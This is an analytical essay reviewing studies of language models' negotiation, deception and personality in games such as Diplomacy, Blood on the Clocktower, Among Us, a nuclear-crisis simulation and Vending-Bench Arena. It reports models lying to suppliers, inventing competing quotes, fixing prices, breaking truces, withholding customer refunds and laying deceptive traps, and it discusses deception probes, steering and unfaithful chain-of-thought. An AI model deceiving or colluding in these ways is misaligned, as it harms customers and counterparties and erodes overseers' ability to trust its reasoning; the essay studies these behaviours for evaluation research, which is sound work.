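If models learn to negotiate from human text, we might expect their messages to resemble those of human players. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, expressing personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. The list has no category for threats or lies, so it describes how players try to win each other over but not whether they are sincere.

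An LLM judge labelled the messages in 4,000 human games. To choose the judge, three of the researchers labelled 128 messages and compared several models' labels with their own, which is a better check than the promise tracker received. Every tactic correlated with gains in supply centres, most strongly discussion of moves (0.24), followed by rapport (0.20). After the researchers controlled for message length, reassurance and sharing information correlated with slightly worse results. These correlations do not show that the tactics cause success, since a player who is already winning may have more to discuss.

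Li and colleagues took 1,000 moments from human games, gave each model the board and the conversation so far, and had it reply to the last message. The models fell short of people most consistently in expressing personal thoughts and reassurance. They also tended to write with more certainty, while people hedged, teased each other and discussed earlier agreements again. One player wrote, "lol, as I said in the beginning, I expected nothing from you."

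People who play Diplomacy online evidently do not write much like R1's threat. Human text includes many styles, and a model told that it is a great power may draw on novels and speeches rather than players' chat. The study cannot show whether R1 itself does this, because the only version of R1 it included was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output. That model tended to affirm alliances while avoiding concrete orders.

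To measure the gap, Li and colleagues gave each message a 1 or 0 for every tactic, divided by its number of sentences, and averaged the results into a list of eight scores. They then calculated the distance between the model's list, m, and the human list, h. One of their measures was the cosine distance:

1 − (m · h)/(‖m‖‖h‖)

Cosine distance compares the mix of tactics and ignores their overall level. The level can mislead because it depends on message length. If a person and a model each propose one move, but the person writes two sentences and the model writes six, the person scores 1/2 and the model 1/6. If all eight of the model's scores were a third of the human ones, the cosine distance would be zero, while the straight-line distance would still show a gap.

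Magistral, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix, and the small version of R1 was furthest from it. Li and colleagues then trained the models on 18,420 turns of human dialogue from periods when players were gaining supply centres. All three moved closer to people, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. Cosine distance fell by 2.2% for the small R1 and 0.7% for Magistral.

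Human examples can therefore change how a model negotiates. But the study did not have the trained models play full games, so it does not show whether a model that had learned to apologise like a successful player would keep its promises more often, less often or as often as before.

### Prompted personalities

People often predict someone's actions from their manner, which works to the extent that personality links the two. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same links hold in models. The study uses a dispute over a sports jersey that a buyer ordered for a sick nephew, in which the buyer and seller argue over a refund, bad reviews and an apology.

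The researchers took 248 conversations between people who had completed a personality test and matched them with simulated disputes between copies of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave each copy a personality using 15 adjectives, such as "very anxious" or "a bit anxious", covering five broad traits that psychologists use.

People high in neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, were less likely to accept an offer, but none of the models showed this pattern. Agreeable characters got worse results in all three models, while no trait reliably predicted how well people did. But extraverted people used more threats and appeals to their rights, as did extraverted versions of GPT-4o mini and Gemini.

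The mismatch is somewhat less certain than it looks. With only 248 human conversations, the study could have missed real but modest effects. The researchers also had agreeable models value the apology differently, based on a pattern in the human data, and each player's score depended on those values. Part of the link between agreeableness and low scores may therefore come from the set-up. Small changes in the wording of the personalities might also change the results, but Kwon and colleagues did not test this.

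Still, telling a model to be anxious did not reliably make it bargain as an anxious person would. Most role-play tests would miss this because, as *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) points out, they mainly score whether the text sounds like the character. A model can pass with the right words while making the same decision it would have made without the role, as it did with Isolde Varne.

The same caution applies to the labels from AI Diplomacy. "Aggressive" is a fair description of R1's message about the Black Sea. But a neighbour deciding whether to leave a port undefended needs to know whether R1 attacks more often after threats than after polite messages in similar positions. If it attacked 60% of the time after threats and 58% after polite messages, the neighbour would learn almost nothing from the tone.

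## What private notes and internal activity show about intention

Even if R1's threats predicted its attacks, they would not show whether R1 had already planned to attack when it wrote them. False promises raise the same problem. To show that a model planned a false promise, researchers need evidence that it had the truth available, wrote something else, and did so for a purpose. The other players see only messages and moves, but researchers can also read the model's private notes and, if the model is open, examine its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it writes.

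### A plan the other players could not see

Some of the clearest written plans come from Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which a small evil team hides among the good players. Only the evil players know who their teammates are. Each day everyone votes on whom to execute, and each night the Demon, who leads the evil team, kills someone. The good team has to execute the Demon before it kills them all.

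The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, finished about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6 on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. A player with a lead of d points should win this share of games:

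1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 430 points gives about a 92% chance of winning. Winning also takes memory, teamwork and, on the good team, the ability to catch other players' lies, so the rating measures much more than deception.

In one game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team. The good players had worked out that Jules was the Demon. One of them, Harper, was the Saint, whose execution would immediately give evil the win. An evil player had the power to become the Demon if Jules died, and wrote privately that the "town wouldn't have any way to know". In public, this player called for Jules's execution and said that if the game continued afterwards, Harper must have lied about being the Saint and should die next, and Harper agreed.

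The accusation against Jules was true, but the test the player proposed was deceptive because the game would continue whether or not Harper was honest. An observer who saw only the public messages might attribute the test to bad reasoning. The private text shows that the player had the information that made the test worthless.

In another game, GPT-6 Astra's Demon was pretending to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil. A teammate whispered that it was "expendable" and suggested that the Demon accuse it. The Demon did so, and the good players executed the teammate. One of them then used a power to confirm that the dead player had been evil, which made the Demon the most trusted player. One copy of the model wrote the plan and another carried it out, so the written text probably helped cause the deception.

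### Skill at an assigned role

The rules had assigned both of these players to the evil team, so the Clocktower results show how well a model can deceive when the game requires it, not how readily it deceives when it has a choice. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) draw this distinction about their own experiments with another hidden-role game. The Four Bridges game comes closer to measuring how readily a model deceives, because its rules give nobody a deceptive role.

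Deception in an assigned role can still be intentional. The player who trapped Harper could have intended to mislead Harper because the rules gave it a reason to. It is less clear whether role-played deception counts as strategic. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) leaves the question open, arguing that calling conduct strategic requires a judgment about what the model would do in other situations. A stick insect, for example, causes false beliefs in its predators without having a strategy that it could change.

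A researcher could measure a model's readiness to lie in Clocktower by finding positions where an evil player has two equally good moves, only one of which requires a lie. If the model usually chose the lie, its role alone would not explain the choice.

### Whether to trust the notes

A model writes its private notes the same way it writes its messages, by producing text that fits the context. Villains in stories have secret schemes, so a model might write one in its notes because it fits the scene, then choose its move for some other reason.

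Reasoning models such as o3 and R1 write a long chain of thought, or working, before each answer. A harness may also ask any model for a diary or a few lines of "private thoughts". Casey and colleagues collected such thoughts in Four Bridges but left them out of their count of deception, because they regarded them as answers to a prompt, written in a field that the model knows the game records. Counting deception from that field would also miss any deception that the model never put into words.

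Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to treating even the chain of thought as thinking. They argue that the name suggests that the model takes steps like a person's and that the text shows how it reached its answer. In their view, this confuses people about what the models are and leads to questionable research. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) similarly argues that a chain of thought can improve a model's answers without having a meaning readers can rely on. It therefore advises against relying on such text to monitor safety until there is better evidence that the text corresponds to the model's internal computation.

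These are good reasons to test the notes, but not to ignore them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) accepts that written reasoning does not always represent the computation behind an answer. It recommends that researchers check whether the text does so whenever they use it as evidence, and describes training methods that make the answer depend more on the written steps.

Private notes that show no plan to deceive are less reliable evidence than notes that do. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report in *Telling FIBS* that developers of frontier models have repeatedly put training pressure on the chain of thought by accident. A model penalised for reasoning that looks bad may learn to write reasoning that looks good without changing its other behaviour. Models are also becoming more capable without written reasoning. A model playing France could therefore attack Munich on purpose without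 writing down a plan. A note that names the victim, the province and the move is much harder to dismiss if the model's orders then match it.

### Editing the diary

The objection that a chain of thought may not explain a model's behavior is weaker for a Diplomacy diary, because the model rereads the diary before it gives its orders. A note that misstates why the model made a promise may still help cause its next move.

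Researchers could test this by changing the notes. Suppose France promises to support Germany into Belgium, then writes that it will take Munich while the German army is away. They could stop the game there and generate France's orders 100 times from each of four versions:

- the original notes
- the same plan in different words
- the notes without the plan
- the notes with a plan to support Germany instead

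Suppose, with invented numbers, that France attacks Munich 80 times with the original notes and 78 times with the reworded ones. If it attacks only 20 times without the plan, the note caused many of the attacks. If it still attacks 75 times, the model probably worked out the attack again from the board. The attack could still be treacherous, because a model that keeps choosing the same attack has a stable strategy whether or not it writes the strategy down.

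The version with the opposite plan would be harder to interpret, because an obedient model might carry out any plan it found in its notes.

Deleting one sentence may also leave the plan in place elsewhere. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) addresses a similar problem in logic and arithmetic tasks by corrupting one step of the model's reasoning and cutting off all the later steps, so later text can't restore what the edit removed. In Diplomacy, researchers would also have to remove the plan from the goals, the ratings of other powers and the earlier diary entries.

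So far, this tests only whether France planned the attack. A plan that first appears in the summary of the talks comes too late to have caused the promise, so to test whether France planned the lie, researchers would need to edit the previous turn's diary and see whether it still made the promise. If France stopped offering support once they removed a plan to lure the German army away from Munich, the offer was probably part of that plan.

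### What the model takes to be true

A liar also has to know that the statement is false. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a benchmark for honesty, separates what a model believes from what it asserts under pressure. To establish a belief, the tester asks a direct question, such as whether a zoo has living woolly mammoths, three times in a neutral setting, and then asks two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The tester then checks whether the model contradicts that belief when another prompt gives it a reason to.

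This works well for facts about the world, but the model cannot look up France's next order, which may not be decided yet when France makes the promise.

### How a probe works

Internal activity offers a way to look for lies without trusting anything the model writes. As a model processes each piece of text, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that turns such a list into a score. Researchers collect activations from examples that they have labelled honest or dishonest, then fit a weight for each number so that the dishonest examples score high. If x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, the estimated probability of dishonesty is:

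1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far the model's activity lies along it.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on the 5,120 activations at layer 20 of Phi-4, a 40-layer Microsoft model. For one set of training examples, they told the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They tested the probes on Among Us, a game in which two impostors try to kill five crewmates, while the crewmates try to identify the impostors and vote them out.

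The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random dishonest example above a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One of the probes scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, even though its training data did not include the game.

But these scores are weaker evidence of intention than they seem. In Among Us, impostors deceive and crewmates almost never lie, so the label "deceptive" largely coincides with "impostor", and a probe could do well by recognising the role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might work for uninteresting reasons like this. The probes also did well on the spoken statement alone, without the reasoning behind it. If the model has only the statement, it has no information about where the speaker really was, so the probe must be picking up something in the wording.

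### The same words, true and false

Hollinsworth and colleagues designed a test whose result wording cannot explain. They used two models that researchers had trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having a particular goal, which was true for one and a lie for the other. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. It detected 94% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 3%. The probe was a small neural network that takes input from many layers and pieces of text at once, so it is more complex than a linear probe.

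Two differently trained models might differ internally for reasons unrelated to lying. The researchers partly addressed this by also testing whether a probe could distinguish a model's true hidden goal from other goals. The probe did so with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

They claim only to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes are false, and deliberately leave intention out. The probe would therefore not be designed to catch the Clocktower player's accusation against Jules, which was true but part of a trap. This is a large gap for negotiation games. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of 1,100 games of Among Us, found that models deceived mostly by equivocating rather than lying outright.

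A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the threshold that matters in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. When the researchers set it to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If the rates at the 1% setting held for 1,000 Diplomacy messages, 50 of them lies, the probe would catch about nine lies and raise about ten false alarms.

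That experiment also illustrates how a probe can detect deception without revealing anyone's intention. Gemini wrote the text, but the researchers measured the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay. The probe could therefore only have detected how GLM represented Gemini's conduct.

### Changing the signal

A signal can accompany deception without causing it. Researchers can test whether a direction in a model's internal activity affects its behavior by steering, which means pushing the activity along that direction while the model writes.

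Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate components. A feature associated with promoting honesty distinguished impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967, and one for acts of deception scored 0.851. But steering Llama 3.3 with the top features did not make it lie less. Weak steering left the impostors' play unchanged, and stronger steering made them hallucinate.

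Casey and colleagues had more success in Four Bridges. They gave Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, the role of the agent that knows which room is deadly, and steered it along a direction associated with honesty. The direction came from an earlier study that used different tasks and shares two authors with this one. The strength α sets how far beyond the average honest example the method pushes the model's activity, so even α = 0 is a weak push. Each row of the table covers 49 games.

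| Condition | Informed agent deceived | Another agent entered the death room | Informed agent had a food room to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Steering, α = 0 | 67% | 80% | 76% |
| Steering, α = 12 | 35% | 69% | 71% |
| Steering, α = 24 | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| Steering, α = 36 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Honesty training | 6% | 22% | 37% |

The steady fall in deception is strong evidence that this direction influences Qwen's behavior. Qwen also did much worse in the game as it became more honest, partly because the other agents were faster and could claim a room first. Steering may also have damaged Qwen's play, although every room choice still registered and no game action failed. Steering the model equally hard in a random direction would help rule out general disruption.

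Steering still does not reveal why Qwen deceived the others, because a strong enough push towards honesty might override a calculated plan, a role or a habit. Training and prompting could do the same. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a range of models that lie, and the best involved prompts that encourage honesty and training on general examples against deception.

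A disreputable persona can push a model toward lying. To collect lies for their dataset, Hollinsworth and colleagues generated long conversations in which the assistant behaved disreputably, then had a model write the last reply, which was often a lie.

Researchers could look for a similar effect inside a model that plays Diplomacy. They could average its activations while it plays a treacherous France, subtract the average for a loyal France, and steer the model along the difference. They could do the same for desperation, using a desperate France and a calm one. They should then compare promises that France would gain by breaking with promises that it wouldn't. If steering towards treachery made France break both kinds more often, the persona would be causing betrayals largely regardless of gain. If France broke only the profitable ones more often, both persona and strategy would be contributing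 to the betrayals.

### From a quotation to an intervention

These kinds of evidence can be ranked by how many innocent explanations they leave. From weakest to strongest:

1. A single quotation, such as R1's threat about the Black Sea. Somebody picked it out because it was striking, and it is compatible with almost any cause.
2. A private plan that comes before a false message, with later moves that match. The plan may still be part of a story the model is telling.
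3. The same sequence in many games, more often when the lie pays than when it doesn't. This makes chance and confusion unlikely, but a model could respond to payoffs without its written plan having any effect.
4. An internal signal that separates a lie from the same words used honestly. This is evidence that the model had the truth available, though not of what it wanted to achieve.
5. An intervention that changes the conduct, such as removing a plan from the notes and finding that the false promise disappears. With suitable controls, this shows that the plan helped to produce the lie.

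The published evidence against o3 includes a diary entry about having misled Germany. This is close to the second level, but o3 wrote the entry afterwards, so it cannot show that o3 planned the lie. Outsiders could edit o3's diary and replay the turn, but they cannot read its activations because OpenAI has not released the model's parameters. DeepSeek has released R1's parameters, so researchers could run all of these tests on R1.

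## Whether a model's profile holds across games and versions

An experiment on o3's diary could prove that o3 planned a particular lie, but calling o3 a liar also predicts that it will lie in other games. Psychologists have argued for decades about how well such predictions work for people, and their tests apply to models too.

### What a trait should predict

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Children who cheated in one setting were only slightly more likely to cheat in another. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that this was typical, and that a person's trait score rarely correlates above about 0.3 with their behavior in a particular situation. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation between people.

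Seymour Epstein replied that a single act is a poor sample and that researchers should average over many. If one act correlates with another at r, then two averages of k acts each should correlate at:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If single acts correlate at r = 0.2, averages of 20 acts correlate at 0.83. One game of Diplomacy may therefore predict o3's next game poorly, even though 20 games predict the following 20 quite well. But the formula assumes that every act is an equally good sample of the same behaviour. After 20 games as France against weak opponents, we would have evidence about how o3 plays in that position, but we would still have to guess how it plays Turkey.

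Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued that the way a person's behavior varies between situations can be stable. Someone may always be quarrelsome with rivals and meek with a boss, and an average of the two would describe neither. Psychologists have pointed out that some situations leave little room for personality. For example, nearly everyone stops at a red light. If every model betrays its allies in a certain game, the game probably explains the betrayal, so evidence for a profile has to come from differences between models in the same position.

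### Fingerprints in the prisoner's dilemma

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, looked for such differences in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Both score 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. After each round, the match ends with a fixed probability, which the models were told.

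A typical tournament began with two copies each of two language models and ten classic strategies, for a total of 24 agents. The best known of these strategies, Tit for Tat, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Over five phases, successful agents multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out. Seven tournaments produced almost 32,000 decisions by language models, each with a written reason.

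Payne and Alloui-Cros concluded that the models have "strategic fingerprints". Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to forgive. All the models received the same prompts, so prompt wording cannot explain the differences.

Some changes in a model's play come from changes in the payoffs rather than from its fingerprint. Suppose the opponent plays Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the match. If the match ends with probability p after each round, constant cooperation earns 3/p on average, and constant defection earns 5 + (1 − p)/p, so cooperation earns more when p is below 50%. The tournaments set p at 10%, 25% and 75%, so a good strategist facing Grim Trigger would look trusting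 at the first two settings and ruthless at the last.

A ruthless move can also come from a misreading. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini defected on the fourth move and wrote that its opponent had "defected twice and cooperated once". The opponent was Generous Tit for Tat, which opens by cooperating, defects only after the other player does, and forgives 10% of defections. Gemini's own earlier defections must therefore have provoked both of its opponent's.

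If Gemini had also defected on the third move, cooperating from then on would have earned it about 9.3 points on average, compared with 5.6 for constant defection. Gemini didn't know which strategy it was facing, but calling the move "ruthless" makes it sound more effective than it was.

There is some evidence that the fingerprints of OpenAI's and Google's models hold across versions, since the researchers tested an older and a newer model from each company. There is much less for Claude's, because the only Claude model tested was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that played in one tournament. The 32,000 decisions are also weaker evidence than the number suggests, because the researchers ran each of the main tournaments once and the moves within a match depend on one another.

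### A hawk, a madman, and Jekyll and Hyde

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) then tested three newer models in a simulated nuclear crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total.

The two models lead rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both assess the situation, forecast the other's next move, and choose a public signal and a private action, which need not match. The options run from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models see descriptions of the options but not the scores Payne assigns them, which range from −95 to 1,000. Using tactical nuclear weapons scores 450, and threatening a strategic nuclear attack scores 850. Occasionally an "accident" replaces a model's choice with a more extreme action, and the opponent doesn't learn that it was an accident.

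Payne called Claude "a calculating hawk". Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time when they scored below 200, but went further than it had announced 70% of the time when they scored between 200 and 500. He called Gemini "the madman" because its actions matched its signals only half the time and it was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. He called GPT-5.2 "Jekyll and Hyde" because it was restrained in open-ended games and aggressive in games with a deadline. The table gives each model's wins and losses against the other two.

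| Model | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

GPT-5.2's win rate therefore rose from 0% to 75%, but the percentages come from four games and eight. We can calculate a 95% confidence interval with Wilson's formula, where p is the share of games won, n is the number of games and z is 1.96:

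[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline (interval 41% to 93%) and none of its four games without one (0% to 49%). The intervals overlap, but a difference this large is still fairly unlikely to arise by chance. If the six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, all six would have been deadline games about 3% of the time.

The mix of opponents also differed. Claude was the opponent in three of GPT-5.2's four open-ended games but only three of its eight games with a deadline. Against Claude, GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games and won all three with a deadline.

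GPT-5.2's actions are better evidence than its win record. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Those percentages fit one of six appearances and eight of eight, if the game it played against itself counts as two appearances. Without that game, the counts are one of four and eight of eight, a split that would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

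Claude's results show why a win rate is a poor measure of character. Claude won every game without a deadline and lost most games with one, but the median of its highest escalation per game was about 850 in both conditions. GPT-5.2's median rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Claude seems to have played much the same way in both conditions, while GPT-5.2 changed how it played.

### What changed GPT-5.2

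Payne acknowledges that each deadline came with its own scenario, so he cannot fully separate their effects. GPT-5.2's open-ended games concerned an alliance or a shift in power, while some of its games with deadlines concerned the survival of a regime or the fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 may have responded to the deadline, to the more desperate scenario, or to both. Running the regime-survival scenario with and without a deadline would help distinguish these effects.

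Escalating before a deadline can be good strategy, because a player who is losing on the last turn has nothing to gain by waiting. GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games is harder to explain as strategy, since it held back even as it kept losing. Payne suggests that training on human ratings made it reluctant to escalate until the only alternative was certain defeat, though he says nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. If he is right, GPT-5.2 has a stable profile of the kind Mischel and Shoda described, holding back while it is losing slowly and escalating when it is about to lose for good. But Payne derived that profile from these games, so testing it requires new ones.

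The other models also formed profiles of GPT-5.2, but these no longer predicted its behavior when the setting changed. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

In another game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly failed to carry out its threats. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 had signalled an escalation to 350 but taken an action worth only 80. On turn 19, it signalled 725 and chose an action worth 725, which an accident raised to 1,000, all-out nuclear war. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint, but its signal that turn matched the action it chose. The earlier empty threats may have been preparation for a surprise, or GPT-5.2 may have kept raising its threats until it carried one out. Some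 of Payne's footnotes record the final result as GPT-5.2's choice, although his main text explains the accident.

### How much of the madman was in the script

The "madman" label has a different problem. One of Payne's examples of Gemini's fondness for seeming irrational is a note that begins "My unpredictable reputation", but according to his footnote, Claude wrote it while playing against another copy of Claude. The Claude that wrote it was playing Beta, one of the two states, and Payne's instructions described Beta's leader as "unpredictable".

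GPT-5.2's opinion of Gemini seems to have come at least partly from the briefing, although Payne says that the models' judgments of each other "emerged organically". GPT-5.2 called Gemini erratic on the basis of "their leadership profile", which sounds like a description of the assigned leader.

The label may still partly fit Gemini. It treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. Counting those turns separately for each leader would show how much of the difference remains when the models play the same leader.

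Other behavior was nearly universal. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games (consistent with 20 of 21), and no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. Either the game pushed every model the same way or their training had something in common. The King's College London press release *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the 95% figure for threats, a much milder claim. Payne's paper reports the same 95% figure for games in which both sides exchanged nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use.

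Payne finds "striking parallels" between the models' personalities in his two studies. OpenAI's models look restrained in both, at least without a deadline, and Gemini looks aggressive in both. Claude fits badly, since it was the "most forgiving" player in 2025 but the hawk in 2026. The later paper calls the earlier Claude a "flexible and sophisticated strategist", which hides the mismatch. Because descriptions this loose are easy to match after the fact, a stricter test would use the first study to predict numbers in the second, such as how often each model would go further than it had signaled.

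### One model family in a simulated market

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has followed one model family more closely in a series of results. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's single-player test, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and its score is averaged over five runs. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email each other, trade and transfer money. They can agree to fix prices, break those agreements, and lie to suppliers and customers.

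Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6, starting with $500, averaged just over $8,000 in the single-player test. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview all formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April 2026 using honest tactics, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was citing Andon's results (Blockchain.News, *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*, 2026).

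Andon Labs found in May that Opus 4.8 behaved better. It still fixed prices, but less often, and Andon Labs found no examples of the other misconduct. But the model ran its business badly. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, often left its machine mostly empty, and lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

Opus 4.8's honesty and its poor results may be connected. Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and a model that bargains less has fewer occasions to lie about a better offer elsewhere. Comparing false claims per negotiation would be fairer than comparing them per run.

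Claude Fable 5 reversed much of the change in June. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it told a supplier about a competing quote that did not exist and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock. In five Arena runs, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8, which accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5, which never did, both finished ahead of Fable 5.

In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. Andon Labs adjusted for this and still found that Fable 5 wrote emails to coordinate more than twice as often as Opus 4.8.

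Claude Opus 5 followed in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that the model invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It also broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

Those counts don't show what share of its truces each model broke. If Opus 5 had joined 22 truces and Sol four, each would have broken half. A price truce also differs from a promise of peace in Diplomacy, because a seller can break it by charging less, which helps customers. The two OpenAI models also behaved differently. GPT-5.5 had refused to collude, but Vending Times (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

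### The record that belonged to another test

Press coverage of Opus 5 often mentioned a balance of $11,182. Vending Times presented it as the highest average in the competition and mentioned the 11 broken agreements in the same sentence, which made breaking them seem profitable.

The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 over five runs of the single-player test, which has no competitors. This was the best result on the leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena round of 24 July with about $7,400. Opus 5, which broke the most truces, came second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3 came third with about $3,200.

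Opus 5 also gained little by refusing refunds. Over six Arena runs, it refunded customers $8.54, while Sol refunded $655, according to TechRepublic. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a run, roughly 1.5% of its final balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty.

In all four of these contests, from April to July, an OpenAI model finished ahead of the newest Claude. The Claude models might have done worse without lying, so these results don't show that lying hurt them.

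### From pacifist to cartel

Every's description of Claude Opus 4 as refusing to betray anyone does not apply to its successors. Claude models are trained separately, and their conduct became worse, then better, then worse again in half a year. Anyone who relies on a profile should therefore apply it only to the version tested.

It is less clear how much of the contrast with 2025 comes from the change of version, because the game changed too. Researchers could separate the two effects by putting Opus 4 and Opus 5 in the same Arena seat against the same opponents, and then in the same Diplomacy positions. Andon's series doesn't allow this kind of comparison even between the newer models, because the opponents changed from round to round.

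Results from another game offer a rough check on the newest models' profiles. In the original Four Bridges game, Opus 5 and Fable 5 always deceived the other players, which fits their conduct in the Arena. But GPT-5.6 Sol deceived them almost as often, and in the Arena it broke only two truces, while Opus 5 broke 11. The Four Bridges results alone would not have predicted that difference.

TechFeed noted that Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Even if that is true in Anthropic's tests, it may not predict how the model behaves in the Arena. Hartshorne and May found that children's honesty in one situation only weakly predicted their honesty in another.

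### Outside the simulation

A model that lies in a simulated market may do so because it recognises the simulation, so it may still be honest in real dealings. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Taken at face value, this reasoning implies that Fable 5 would pay real customers.

In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". It later considered proposing a price-fixing agreement that it thought could pass as "market stabilization". The simulation may be one of several excuses available to the model, and there would be others in a real market.

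Recognising a simulation can also make a model more careful. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because doing so was "probably against the rules", and at other times it considered what penalties the simulation might include. Andon Labs concluded that it held back to avoid consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. If so, Opus 4.8 might behave worse in a real market where it expected nobody to check.

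Anthropic let a modified version of an earlier Claude run a small, real shop in its San Francisco office. The model lost money, claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees goad it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It did not seem ruthless. But it was an older model, and its customers enjoyed teasing it, so the shop being real may not explain the difference from the Arena.

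A better test would have the same version of Claude run a real shop and a simulated copy with the same suppliers, prices and complaints. Researchers would count the refunds and false claims in each. They would also have to check whether the model believed each shop was real, because if it mistook the real shop for a test, its behavior there would reveal little about how it treats real customers.

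### What models write about themselves

A model's answers to a personality questionnaire may not predict its conduct. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a dissociation between how language models describe themselves and how they behave.

The games show the same gap between what models write and what they do. In Payne's crisis game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" but escalated to 850 on the same turn. Gemini wrote that its unpredictable image hid a calculating mind, but Payne found its play erratic. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

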